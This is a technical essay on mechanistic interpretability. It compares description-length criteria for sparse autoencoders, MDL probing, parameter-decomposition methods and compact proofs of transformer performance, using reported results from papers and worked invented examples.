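Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose to choose between SAEs by description length. A sender wants a friend to be able to reproduce a network's activations to within a tolerance ε. She sends the code z for each token and, once, the decoder that turns codes back into activations. This is a two-part code, with a length of

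DL = (bits for all the codes z) + (bits for the decoder).

The best sparse autoencoder is the one with the smallest description length among those whose loss is below a threshold ε. The loss can be the reconstruction error or how much worse the network's predictions get when the reconstructions replace its activations.

A feature's strength is a real number, which could take any number of bits to send exactly. So the sender rounds the strengths as coarsely as she can without pushing the loss past the tolerance. She then gives each feature's common values short codewords, so a feature that is nearly always off takes very few bits per token.

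For quick estimates there is a simpler upper bound,

DL ≲ L0 × (B + log₂ D) bits per token,

where B is the number of bits for each strength and log₂ D is the number needed to say which of the D features it belongs to. Ayonrinde and colleagues apply this to a public SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 features, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per strength, and get 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 activations directly, also at 7 bits each, takes 5,376.

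*Interpretability as Compression* also considers the copying dictionary, which has one feature for each possible sequence of 128 tokens, and gives its length as 13,993 bits. This seems to be a mistake. In comments on the forum version, the authors explain that they multiplied the 1,999 bits needed to name a sequence by the 7 bits for a strength, but their formula adds the two, which gives 2,006. The SAE still has the shortest code, but it is the only one of the three that loses information, since it reproduces 93% of the variance in the activations (a measure of how much they vary from token to token). No sender could transmit the copying dictionary, because it has more entries than there are atoms in the universe.

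### What a larger dictionary has to save

Some invented numbers show how the formula trades dictionary size against sparsity. An SAE has 16,384 features, an L0 of 64 and 8 bits per strength. Naming one of 16,384 features takes 14 bits, so a token takes

64 × (14 + 8) = 1,408 bits.

Doubling the dictionary to 32,768 features adds one bit to each feature's index. At the same error, the larger dictionary gives a shorter code only if L0 falls from 64 to 61 or lower, since 61 × 23 is 1,403 bits and 62 × 23 is 1,426, compared with 64 × 22 = 1,408 for the smaller dictionary. If the new features only split old ones in two and the number of active features stays the same, the message gets 64 bits longer without adding any detail needed to meet the error tolerance.

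This code wastes bits by specifying the order of the active features, which doesn't matter. A code that encodes the whole set at once saves about 296 bits per token. But it saves nearly as much with the larger dictionary, so the required L0 only drops from 61 to 60.

The decoder's length matters more when data are scarce. A dictionary of 16,384 directions, each with 768 numbers at 8 bits, takes about 100.7 million bits. Spread over one million tokens, this adds 100.7 bits to each. Doubling the dictionary adds as much again, so L0 has to fall to 56 before the larger dictionary gives the shorter description. Over 100 million tokens, the original dictionary adds only about one bit per token, and the threshold returns to 61. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave the decoder out of their calculations because the dataset is large. This makes the answer independent of the number of tokens, but it also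 means that extra dictionary entries add almost nothing to the description length apart from longer names.

### Strokes, dots and whole digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. They trained BatchTopK SAEs of many widths and sparsities and compared settings that reached the same error on test images, 0.0150. Rounding the strengths to about 5 bits changed the error by only about 0.0001.

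An intermediate setting gave the shortest code, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. With narrower dictionaries and more active features, most of the bits encoded the features' strengths, and the features were small fragments or vague patterns spread over the image. With the widest dictionaries, few features were active (low L0), but identifying them among so many took a lot of bits, and the features resembled whole digits from the training set.

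Strokes are an attractive answer, and the researchers did not have to choose that level of detail by eye. But the evidence for the method is still that the result looks right to people, on one small dataset and at one tolerance. A reader of the forum version asked whether one SAE might beat another at a low number of bits and lose to it at a high number. An author replied that they would expect this with the same precision throughout, but had not tested it rigorously. If they are right, which SAE is best for a set of activations depends on the tolerance chosen.

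Ayonrinde and colleagues also require, apart from short description length, that each feature be understandable without reference to the others, so that the explanation of several active features is the sum of their separate explanations. They call this independent additivity. A dictionary of 16,384 features has 134 million pairs, too many for anyone to keep track of how they all interact. A decoder that combined features in complicated ways might compress the activations further, but a reader couldn't tell what one feature did without knowing the rest. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore exclude such decoders, however short their codes, and compute the length of z by adding up the bits for each feature.

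### When one feature becomes several

As dictionaries grow, one broad feature often divides into several narrow ones, which is called feature splitting. In one early example, a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. Some splits introduce a useful distinction, but others produce dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts, which suggests that the SAE split the feature because doing so lowered its sparsity penalty.

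Ayonrinde and colleagues analyse a simple case with two concepts, A and B, each either present or absent. A dictionary can have either one feature for each concept or three features, for A alone, B alone and both together, at most one of which is active at a time. Both dictionaries reconstruct everything, but the second always has the lower L0, so a sparsity penalty always favours splitting. Description length favours splitting only sometimes. In the following invented case, A and B each occur in 10% of tokens.

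| How often A and B occur together | L0 with two features | L0 with three | Bits with two features | Bits with three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of tokens (by chance) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 8% of tokens | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

The two-feature dictionary has a slightly shorter code when the concepts are independent, but a separate feature for the pair saves a quarter of the bits when they usually occur together.

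These differences depend on coding each feature separately. A code that exploited the correlation between features would take the same number of bits with either dictionary (0.938 in the first row and 0.680 in the second), because the receiver can work out the features of one from those of the other. So independent additivity, a rule adopted to help human readers, discourages splitting here, while compression alone would not.

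The two criteria also diverge on hierarchies. An ordinary SAE with a low L0 has one feature for birds and another for all other animals. Ayonrinde and colleagues prefer to send "animal" first and add "bird" only when it applies. If 10% of tokens concern animals and 2% concern birds, this takes 0.541 bits per token, against 0.544 for the ordinary arrangement. The saving is tiny but always there, although L0 rises from 0.10 to 0.12. The hierarchical arrangement also preserves the general concept of an animal, which the ordinary one loses.

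In other cases, description length favours the combined features it was supposed to prevent. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that represents one of three colours and one of three shapes. A dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and each shape, or nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". Suppose that all nine combinations are equally common and that each feature is simply on or off. By the method of Ayonrinde and colleagues, the six features take 5.51 bits per input and the nine take 4.53. Sending the three extra directions, each made up of 768 8-bit numbers, takes 18,432 bits, so the larger dictionary gives the shorter total after about 19,000 inputs. Colour and shape vary independently here, which is the usual reason to treat them as separate variables. But every input has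 both a colour and a shape, so merging them leaves one active feature to report instead of two.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that no method based on reconstruction error alone can reliably separate two features that always appear together in the data.

### Eight dictionaries for one layer

Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of between 768 and 98,304 features. They compared pairs of SAEs by adding features from the larger to the smaller. If adding a feature reduced the reconstruction error, it carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. If the error increased, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the feature could only replace existing ones. They found features of both kinds. In the SAE with 1,536 features, 657 had no close match in the SAE with 768, including one for the phrase "make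 sure".

The larger dictionaries also contained combinations. Leask and colleagues trained a further SAE, with 2,304 features, on the directions in the dictionary with 49,152 features. It split each direction into about four parts. The parts of a feature for Einstein included scientists, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the original feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts reproduce only 55% of the variance in the original directions, so the decomposition is far from complete.

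Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and they recommend trying several sizes for each task. One might expect description length to pick one. The first four columns of the table come from their measurements, and the last is calculated with the simple formula, using 8 bits per strength.

| Features | L0 | Squared error | Loss recovered | Bits per token |
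|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 91.5% | 619 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 95.5% | 830 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 97.1% | 948 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 97.8% | 1,000 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 98.0% | 1,079 |

Loss recovered measures how well GPT-2 still predicts the next token when the SAE's reconstructions replace the layer's activations. A score of 100% means it predicts as well as before, and 0% means it does as badly as when all the activations are set to zero.

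Every increase in size lengthens the code and improves the fit, so the choice depends on how much error is tolerated. If the squared error may be as high as 2, the shortest adequate code among the eight has 3,072 features. At 1.5 it has 12,288, and at 1.2 it has 98,304. Returns diminish as size increases. Going from 768 features to 12,288 adds 329 bits per token and recovers another 5.6 percentage points of loss, while the last doubling adds 79 bits and recovers 0.2 points. But these SAEs all had the same sparsity penalty, and finding the shortest code would also require varying the penalty at each size.

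### Too few active features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 has a correct value and that researchers usually set it too low. They built artificial data from 50 known directions, with an average of 11 present at a time. SAEs with L0 set to 11 recovered the directions. With L0 set to 5, each feature mixed its main direction with positive amounts of directions that tended to occur with it and negative amounts of directions that tended not to. In a language model, a feature for French poetry might include a negative amount of the direction for Harry Potter.

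The mixtures reduce the error. With 5 features active, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true directions. The simple formula for description length does not distinguish them, because both codes have 5 active features out of 50. If the tolerance is 3, only the mixed dictionary qualifies, unless the true one uses more active features and therefore a longer code. Choosing the shortest code within a loose tolerance can therefore select the wrong directions.

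The true directions in a real network are unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for signs of mixing. If many features contain parts of the same underlying direction, the average similarity between pairs of features will rise. In SAEs with 32,768 features for two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. An L0 of about 200 also gave the best results on more than 100 tests of whether a few features reveal some property of the text. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say the measure is better at ruling out bad values of L0 than at finding the best one, since it sometimes barely changes over a wide range. They suspect that at an L0 of 750 some features in Gemma were active too often and others not often enough, in which case no single L0 would suit them all.

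Too low an L0 may also explain some feature splitting. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which are networks that turn a text into one list of numbers. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a close match in every larger dictionary. Some features split as the dictionary grew, then reappeared in still larger dictionaries. In the 512-feature dictionary, one feature for the prefix "a" detected 96% of the cases that began with "ab". In the 2,048-feature dictionary it detected 24%, because a separate feature for "ab" detected the rest. At the largest sizes, a feature for the whole prefix reappeared alongside the narrower ones.

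The temporary splitting disappeared when Peng and colleagues raised the number of active features (L0) in the smaller SAEs from 32 to 128, matching the largest SAE. But at a fixed width, that increase makes the code four times as long by the simple formula. Minimising description length would therefore select the sparser setting, where the general feature goes missing, unless the tolerance is tight enough to require the extra features.

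Their theory also specifies conditions under which a unique best dictionary exists. They assume that each list of activations is an exact sum of at most K out of M underlying directions. If the data include every combination of K directions at freely varying strengths, no dictionary that meets their technical conditions can reconstruct everything with fewer than K active features, and any dictionary with fewer than M entries needs at least 2K. (They call K the "description length", but it counts features, not bits.) Counting bits gives the same ranking unless the smaller dictionary is tiny. With 131,072 underlying directions and 8 bits per strength, a smaller dictionary that needs 2K active features has a shorter code only if it has fewer than 23 entries. The theorem doesn't cover the colour-and-shape example, because its data don't include every combination of directions (no input is both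 red and blue).

It is unclear how far this undermines the findings on GPT-2. The largest dictionary that Leask and colleagues trained had 128 times as many features as the layer had activations, compared with 43 and 32 times in the two embedding models, so having too small a dictionary for the layer does not by itself explain the combinations they saw. But their L0 was about 43, which might be low enough to cause splitting. Repeating the GPT-2 comparison with several times as many active features would help.

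### Paying for the errors as well

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that minimum description length cannot choose L0 for a dictionary of a given size. The method compares SAEs with nearly equal error, and changing L0 at a fixed size changes the error. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, get round this by adding the errors to the message. Their code has four parts:

L(x) = (which features are active) + (their strengths) + (the remaining error) + (the dictionary, spread over N tokens).

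The third part contains just enough correction to bring any reconstruction within the tolerance, so large errors make an SAE's description longer. The dictionary now adds to the length too, at ½ log₂ N bits for each adjustable number, the same rate as in Grünwald and Roos's general formula for statistical models.

To set the tolerance, Fel and colleagues rounded the activations of DINOv3, a large vision model, more and more coarsely and measured how well simple classifiers could still use them. Performance at identifying and outlining objects hardly dropped as long as the rounded activations reproduced at least about 80% of the variance, while estimating depth required about 90%. This method bases the tolerance on how useful the activations remain, though the result differs between tasks.

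They used the code to compare ordinary SAEs with dictionaries whose entries are blocks of several directions that switch on and off together. A block can represent a concept that varies continuously. In InceptionV1, an older vision model, for example, separate SAE features respond to curves at different angles, while a single block covers every angle. Identifying the active blocks also takes fewer bits. If each block has three directions, specifying which 32 of 4,096 blocks are active takes about 266 bits, while specifying which 96 of 12,288 directions are active in an SAE of the same size takes about 805.

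Across 288 trained dictionaries, block codes were generally shorter than the corresponding SAE codes. The best block size was usually two to four directions in one design and one to three in another, where a block of one direction is an ordinary SAE feature. Code length changed little near the best block size, and Fel and colleagues rely only on the finding that block codes are generally shorter, not on any particular block size.

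This suggests that some feature splitting comes from the form of the code. An SAE limited to single directions has to cut a continuous range of angles into slices, and a larger dictionary cuts it into thinner ones. Description length can compare only the codes that people have thought to try, so minimizing it led to slices until blocks were included among the candidates.

### Bits spent on what the network ignores

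All these codes describe activations, but a network may not use everything its activations contain. In the network that adds three digits, for example, the output depends on h₁ and h₂ only through their sum, S. If all the digits are equally likely, sending both activations takes 6.64 bits per input, while sending S takes 4.03, so an exact code for the activations uses 2.61 bits on distinctions that don't affect the output.

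Allowing some error can make the problem worse. The difference between the two activations, h₁ − h₂, is 3(a − b), which varies much more than their sum, a + b. A description that keeps only the difference reproduces 90% of the variance in the pair, but it is almost useless for predicting the output, because the best estimate of a + b is 9 whatever the difference is. A description that keeps only the sum reproduces 10% of the variance and predicts the output perfectly, given c. Only the description that keeps the difference meets an error tolerance of 10% of the variance.

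Measuring the tolerance by the network's own predictions, as Ayonrinde and colleagues allow, reverses this conclusion. But their experiment on digits used reconstruction error, and they calculated their GPT-2 comparison from published settings, so neither shows which grain a causal tolerance would lead to. The losses that Leask and colleagues measured come closer to showing this. If a reconstruction must recover 97% of GPT-2's loss, the smallest of their eight dictionaries that qualifies has 12,288 features.

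Replacing a whole list of activations tests the features only as a group, because the active features can add up to nearly the right total even when none of them corresponds to anything the network uses as a unit. Changing one feature at a time is a harder test. Fel and colleagues steered an image generator, SDXL, by moving along the directions within a block. This is evidence that the network uses some of the structure they found, but it doesn't show whether shorter codes find more of that structure.

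Researchers have also tried to steer language models by turning up single SAE features, often with disappointing results. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that mixed features are part of the cause. Turning up a feature that combines several animals could push the model towards a token that is a dog, a cat, a bird and a fish at once, a combination it would never have encountered in training.

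## Description length applied to probes and to a network's weights

The codes for sparse autoencoders describe a network's activations. Earlier work applied description length to labels, such as the part of speech of each word in a text, and more recent work applies it to the network's weights.

### Sending the labels

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from a network's activations while the network stays fixed. Even if a probe identifies parts of speech with 97% accuracy, the network may not represent them. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang assigned every word in a vocabulary a random part of speech and found that probes could learn these labels about as well as the real ones.

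Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with the length of a message. The sender and the receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The sender could state the probe's weights and then the labels, as in a two-part code. A simpler method, the online code, never states the probe at all:

1. The two agree on the probe's design, its random starting point and its training procedure.
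2. The sender transmits a small first block of labels without compression, at log₂ K bits each if there are K possible labels.
3. Both train the probe on that block. They started from the same place, so they end up with identical probes.
4. The sender encodes the next block with the probe's predicted probabilities, so likely labels take few bits.
5. Both retrain on everything sent so far, and the process repeats until no labels remain.

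A property that the probe learns from a few examples gives a short message, because most of the blocks are then cheap. In this invented case there are 1,600 labels with four possible values:

| Labels in the block | Bits per label, real property | Bits per label, random labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 200 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 400 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 800 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total bits | 470 | 1,060 |

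Both probes perform equally well by the end of training, so testing them only then would not distinguish them. The random labels take more than twice as many bits to encode because the probe had to see more of them before it could predict the rest well.

Voita and Titov ran the comparison on ELMo, a language model from 2018, using about 950,000 labelled words. Code lengths are in thousands of bits.

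| Layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Code, real labels | Code, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, accuracy is higher for the random labels. This layer represents each word without its context. That is enough to predict a random label, which depends only on the word, but the real part of speech of a word like "run" depends on the sentence. The real labels still have the shorter code, because the probe has to memorise the random ones word by word. At layer 1, accuracy is higher for the real labels, but by less than six points, even though the code for the random labels is five times as long. Voita and Titov also tried ten probe designs at layer 0. Ranking the two sets of labels by accuracy gave the wrong order for eight of the designs, while ranking them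 by code length gave the right order for all ten.

Their version of the two-part code gave the same result, and it shows that the extra bits go into describing a larger probe. It removes units that the probe doesn't need. The layer 0 probe started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each and kept 33 and 49 units for the real labels, compared with 214 and 137 for the random ones.

Researchers still use these probes, for example in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025). For choosing a grain, though, they help only with properties someone has already thought to label. A short code means a certain kind of classifier learns the property easily from the activations, but the network may not use the property. The ratio between two codes also depends on the amount of data. If the invented example continued for another 14,400 labels at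 0.1 bits each in both codes, the gap would still be 590 bits, but the longer code would be only 1.3 times as long as the shorter one.

### Splitting the weights into components

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, start from the weights. Suppose a network has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The fact may involve weights in several layers, but the network needs it on very few inputs, and on all the others removing it should change nothing. Their method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), looks for components of this kind. Each component is a list of numbers as long as the network's own list of weights, and training pushes the components towards three properties:

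- Faithfulness: the components add up to the original weights.
- Minimality: on any input, a few components are enough to reproduce the network's output.
- Simplicity: each component involves as little computational machinery as possible.

To enforce minimality, APD estimates how much each component affects the output on a given input, keeps the most influential ones, and runs the network with only their sum as its weights. Training then reduces the difference between this output and the original network's.

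The stand-in for description length is rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it reads from and writes to. A rank-one matrix reads one direction and writes one, so a 768-by-768 matrix of rank one takes only 1,536 numbers to write down, against 589,824 for an arbitrary matrix of that size. For each input x, APD would ideally minimise

Σ_c s_c(x) Σ_l rank(P_{c,l}),

where P_{c,l} is the part of component c in weight matrix l, and s_c(x) is 1 if the component is active on x and 0 if it is not. Rank changes in whole steps, which makes it awkward to train on. Braun and colleagues therefore use a smoother quantity that adds up the strengths of a matrix's directions (its singular values), each raised to a power below 1. The training loss never counts actual bits.

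We can see what this measure rewards in the network that adds three digits. The nine weights leading into its middle layer split exactly into three rank-one components:

- The first gives h₁ and h₂ half of a + b each.
- The second gives c to h₃.
- The third adds 3(a − b)/2 to h₁ and subtracts the same amount from h₂.

The third component cancels out, so removing it never changes the output. It holds exactly the distinctions that a code for the activations wasted bits on. The first two components are the partial-sum algorithm, which is what one would hope to find.

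However, a different split scores better. A single rank-one component can give each of the three units a third of a + b + c, and what remains of the weights then has no effect on the output. The active rank falls from 2 to 1 and every answer is still right, but the calculation no longer includes a + b as a step. Braun and colleagues recognize that a decomposition might produce the right outputs by a different computation, and in some cases they also train it to match some of the hidden activations. Requiring it to match h₁ + h₂ would rule out the merged component, but requiring it to match h₁ and h₂ separately would bring back the useless third component, so someone still has to choose which activations to match.

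They tested APD on three small networks whose mechanisms they knew. The first compresses 5 input features into 2 dimensions, or 40 into 10 in a larger version. APD found a component for each feature, pointing in almost exactly the right direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.996, where 1 is perfect), though about 7 to 11% too small. Singular value decomposition, the standard method for splitting a matrix, could not have done this because it never finds more parts than the matrix has dimensions. The second network computes 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, and APD again found a component for each function. Switching off half the components hardly changed the output as long as the relevant ones stayed on. The third network spreads the same task over two layers. APD found components that crossed both layers, but more of them mixed two functions than in the second network.

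These results are encouraging, but they come from networks built to have clear parts. Even in these networks, the version with 5 features was brittle and needed special treatment.

### A whole language model

Each APD component is as large as the network, so a thousand components take a thousand times the network's memory. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), which Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey introduced in 2025, uses smaller pieces. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes the changes. Each piece is a rank-one part of a single weight matrix, and researchers can group pieces into larger components afterwards. A second network learns to predict how important each piece is on each input, from 0 to 1. Training shrinks the unimportant pieces by random amounts, in random combinations, and penalises any change in the output.

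Without a test of this kind, a worthless decomposition could score best. It could have one small component for each training input, which reproduces the output for that input alone, and a final component that makes the total equal the original weights. This would be a table of memorised answers. The measure counts only the components active on each input, here just one, so the size of the table would add nothing to the length. The random ablations exclude such a decomposition because partly switching on the components for other inputs would spoil the output.

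Random sampling can miss damaging combinations, however. Bushnaq and colleagues found that after training with random ablations alone, a deliberate search could still find ablations that made the output worse than random guessing. Their method, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), includes such a search in the training. They applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, splitting every weight matrix except those that convert tokens to activations and back. Earlier work with SPD had split at most a single layer of GPT-2 Small.

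VPD's measure of simplicity also penalizes each use of a piece more heavily the more often the network uses that piece. Halving that frequency lowers the penalty per use by about 1. Without this addition, counting active pieces would give no reason to separate two unrelated computations that share a rank-one piece but are never needed at the same time. The rationale for the penalty comes from coding. An error in a frequently used piece does more harm, so its numbers need more bits of precision.

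The decomposition of the language model uses about 10,000 pieces, of which an average of 205 matter for any one token. With all the pieces switched on, the model's prediction loss is 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. With only the pieces that matter for each token switched on, the loss rises to 2.94, which the original model reached after about 12% of its training.

Depending on which matrices they come from, 205 pieces contain between 0.3 and 0.8 million numbers, a small fraction of the 28 million weights that VPD split. But all 10,000 pieces together contain between 15 and 38 million, so the complete set may well be longer than the weights. The decomposition therefore shortens the description of what the network does on one token, but it may not compress the network at all. A sparse autoencoder's code differs because it includes the dictionary only once and spreads its length over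 all the tokens.

VPD still needs a tolerance. After 20 steps of searching for damaging ablations, the output differs from the original by a KL divergence (a standard measure of the distance between predictions) of 0.83, and after 320 steps by 40.2. Bushnaq and colleagues want to reduce this difference, but not to zero. A network may hold many circuits that are idle on a given input but each add a little noise, most of which cancels out. An unrestricted search could remove only the circuits with negative noise, leaving the positive noise to add up. To survive this, a decomposition would have to count every idle circuit as active, so no description would be short. They haven't settled how much robustness is enough, and suggest asking which ablations people would realistically perform. They also propose ranking the pieces, so that a reader could choose anything from a short, rough account to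 a long, exact one.

### How far the weights can be rounded

Description length can also be measured for the trained weights themselves. The usual formula, which assigns half of log₂ n bits to each parameter, assumes that different parameter values give different predictions. Neural networks break this assumption because many settings of the weights give the same predictions. Singular learning theory is the branch of statistics that studies such models.

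Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, use it to extend description length to neural networks. They construct a two-part code that gives a hypothesis a short codeword if a large volume of weight settings produces nearly the same predictions. The logic is that a large target needs less precision to hit. Suppose the data come from some distribution q that the network can represent exactly. Compared with an ideal code based on q itself, the message is then longer by

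λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term.

The learning coefficient λ measures how quickly the volume of good settings shrinks as we tolerate less error. For an error tolerance ε, the volume shrinks roughly as ε^λ, with a smaller correction given by m. In an ordinary model with d parameters, λ is d/2, which gives the usual formula, but in a neural network it can be much smaller.

The adding network has twelve weights, but its output depends on them only through three numbers, the multipliers that the whole network applies to a, b and c. If we treat its outputs as predictions with a little random noise, λ is 3/2, whereas twelve independent parameters would give 6. With 1,000 observations, the leading term is about 15 bits instead of 60.

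Nobody knows λ for large networks, so Urdshals and colleagues estimate a local version by sampling weight settings near the trained one and measuring how much worse the network predicts with them. They did this for checkpoints of Pythia, a family of public language models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They then rounded the weights increasingly coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5, a tolerance they chose because the curves of loss against coarseness bend near there. Models with a larger estimated λ needed finer rounding. Over a large range of checkpoints, the number of rounding levels rose linearly with the estimated λ (R² = 0.98), though the fit leaves out some checkpoints.

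The straight line in the number of levels is slightly odd, because the paper's formula predicts a straight line in the bits per weight, and the number of levels grows exponentially with the bits. Over a narrow range, either relationship can look straight. I therefore take the experiment as good evidence that the estimates rank models by compressibility, and weaker evidence for the exact formula. The estimates also depend on the settings of the sampling procedure.

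A compressible network does not necessarily have a short explanation. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 6.9 billion parameters still takes 27.6 billion bits, and it has as many weights to understand as before. λ also doesn't show how a network computes its answers. Another adding network could have the middle units a, 2b − c and 2c − b, so that it adds b and c first. Its λ is also 3/2, although its partial-sum algorithm is different. Braun and colleagues set out to find which weights matter on which inputs, but λ can't show this because it is an average over all the data.

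### Four objects, four grains

The information that a shortest description keeps therefore depends on what it describes. The adding network computes a + b as an intermediate step, and its activations also encode a − b, which does not affect the output.

| What the message describes | Does it keep a − b? | Does it keep a + b as a separate step? |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Only if someone chose it as a label | Only if someone chose it as a label |
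| Activations, exactly | Yes | Yes |
| Components active on an input | No | Only if the training also matches h₁ + h₂ |
| Weights, up to equal predictions | No | No |

Only the third row can give the partial-sum algorithm without extra detail or a label chosen in advance, and it needs help to do so. Bushnaq and colleagues would rather shorten the sequence of operations that the network performs on an input, including the nonlinear steps where its components interact. They call the length of the active weights "merely a proxy measure" for this, and say that nobody has a principled, general measure of how simple a component's computation is.

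## Compact proofs: turning an explanation into a performance guarantee

An explanation's description length is measured in bits, whereas the compact proofs approach looks at how much computation it takes to check a proof based on the explanation. Anyone who understands how a network does its task should be able to prove that it does the task well without trying every input. A better explanation should lead to a proof that takes less computation to check or gives a stronger guarantee.

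A compact proof proves a bound on a model's performance and takes less computation to check than running the model on every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed the method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* and tried it on small networks that return the largest of a few numbers.

### A theorem for every network and a calculation for one

Every proof in the study has a conclusion of the form

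E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b.

Here t is an input, M(t) is the model's output and l is the correct answer. The function f scores the output against the correct answer, and E is the average over a stated distribution of inputs. In the study, f is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, and all inputs are equally likely, so the bound means that the model gets at least a fraction b of all possible inputs right. A test on sampled inputs can only estimate the model's accuracy.

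The proof uses a computation, C, and a theorem, Q. C takes a model's weights and returns a number. Q states that, for any model of the same design, this number is never higher than the model's true average score. People prove Q mathematically, without looking at particular weights, and then run C on the model they care about to get the bound b. The full proof consists of Q and a record of every step in that run.

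The network that adds three digits is a simple example. The output of any network of its shape depends only on three multipliers, one for each digit, and each multiplier is a sum of three products of weights. Let C compute the multipliers and return 1 if they all equal 1, and 0 otherwise. The theorem is then easy to prove, because a network whose multipliers are all 1 is right on every input, and no network has an accuracy below 0. Running C takes nine multiplications and six additions, while running the network on all 1,000 inputs takes about 20,000 operations and gives the same guarantee of 100% accuracy.

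A bound can also be true but useless. If one multiplier were 1.001, every output would be within 0.01 of the right sum and rounding to the nearest whole number would correct it, but C would still return a bound of 0.

For all but very small networks, the weights alone take up far more space than Q, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the amount of computation needed to run C. They report how this amount grows with the size of the network and the input, and approximately how many arithmetic operations C performs. They measure tightness by dividing b by the model's true accuracy.

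Two proofs about a model's accuracy need no explanation of how the model works. One shows that accuracy is at least 0, which takes no computation. The other runs the model on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but makes the longest proof. To get a proof between these extremes, a researcher uses an explanation to identify which parts of the model matter and how. The proof handles those parts accurately and assumes that the rest take whatever values would reduce accuracy most, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. A search for damaging ablations, like the one Bushnaq and colleagues ran, may miss the worst one, but a proof has to account for it even if nobody can find it.

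The explanation can come from any method. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a verifier, a program that takes a model's weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound on the model's performance. A tighter bound indicates a more accurate explanation, and a bound that takes less computation to check indicates a simpler one.

### A network that picks the largest number

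The networks in the study are tiny transformers. A transformer is the type of network behind most language models, and it moves information between tokens through a mechanism called attention. Each input is a sequence of K tokens, which are whole numbers from 0 to 63, and the correct output is the largest number in the sequence. In the main experiments K is 4, so there are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs.

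Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks on this task, each with a different random seed. They trained each network on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the possible inputs. The networks' accuracy across all possible inputs averaged 99.92%.

Each network has one layer, which contains a single attention head and nothing else. It produces an answer in four steps:

1. The head gives each token a score, which can depend on the token, its position and the last token in the sequence.
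2. A function called softmax turns the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1. A token with score s gets a share proportional to e^s.
3. Each token has a list of 64 numbers, one for each possible answer. The network multiplies each list by that token's share and adds up the results.
4. It adds another list, which depends only on the last token, and outputs the answer with the highest total. This last contribution is called the direct path, because it goes around the attention head.

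In the trained model, a token's attention score rises by about 1.24 for each increase of 1 in the token's value, so 41 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as 40. The last token makes almost no difference to the scores. Each token's list of 64 numbers is highest at the entry for that token, so the head copies whatever it attends to, except for roughly the seven smallest tokens. This exception matters only when all four tokens are that small, which happens in about 0.01% of sequences. Positions hardly matter either, since removing their effect on attention left the average accuracy at 99.93%.

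The short explanation is that the network gives most of its attention to the largest number and copies it. All 151 networks work in much the same way. But words like "most", "almost" and "hardly" are too imprecise for a proof, and the proofs differ in how they handle this imprecision.

### From 16.8 million cases to 179,000

The brute-force proof runs the network on every sequence and doesn't use the explanation. Adding one token to the sequence therefore makes the proof at least 64 times as long. Gross and colleagues estimate that it takes about 2^47 operations for K = 4. A network with 8,320 weights needs about 2^16 operations per input, or 2^40 for all inputs, so the estimate may include work that an efficient program would do only once. By either count, it is by far the longest proof in the study.

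The next proof uses the division into attention, copying and the direct path. The head's output is a weighted average of the tokens' lists, and a weighted average is never more extreme than the most extreme item in it. Replacing a token also changes the weights, so the researchers prove a version of this fact that allows for the change. For example, suppose the network is right on the sequence 50, 12, 31, 20 when 31 is replaced by a second 12, and also when 12 is replaced by a second 31, whatever the order of the first three tokens. Then it must also be right on the original sequence.

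C therefore needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers, which are the largest, the last and one other. It also assumes the worst order for the tokens before the last. For K = 4, this leaves about 179,000 cases. The number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size (the number of possible tokens), so the researchers call this the cubic proof.

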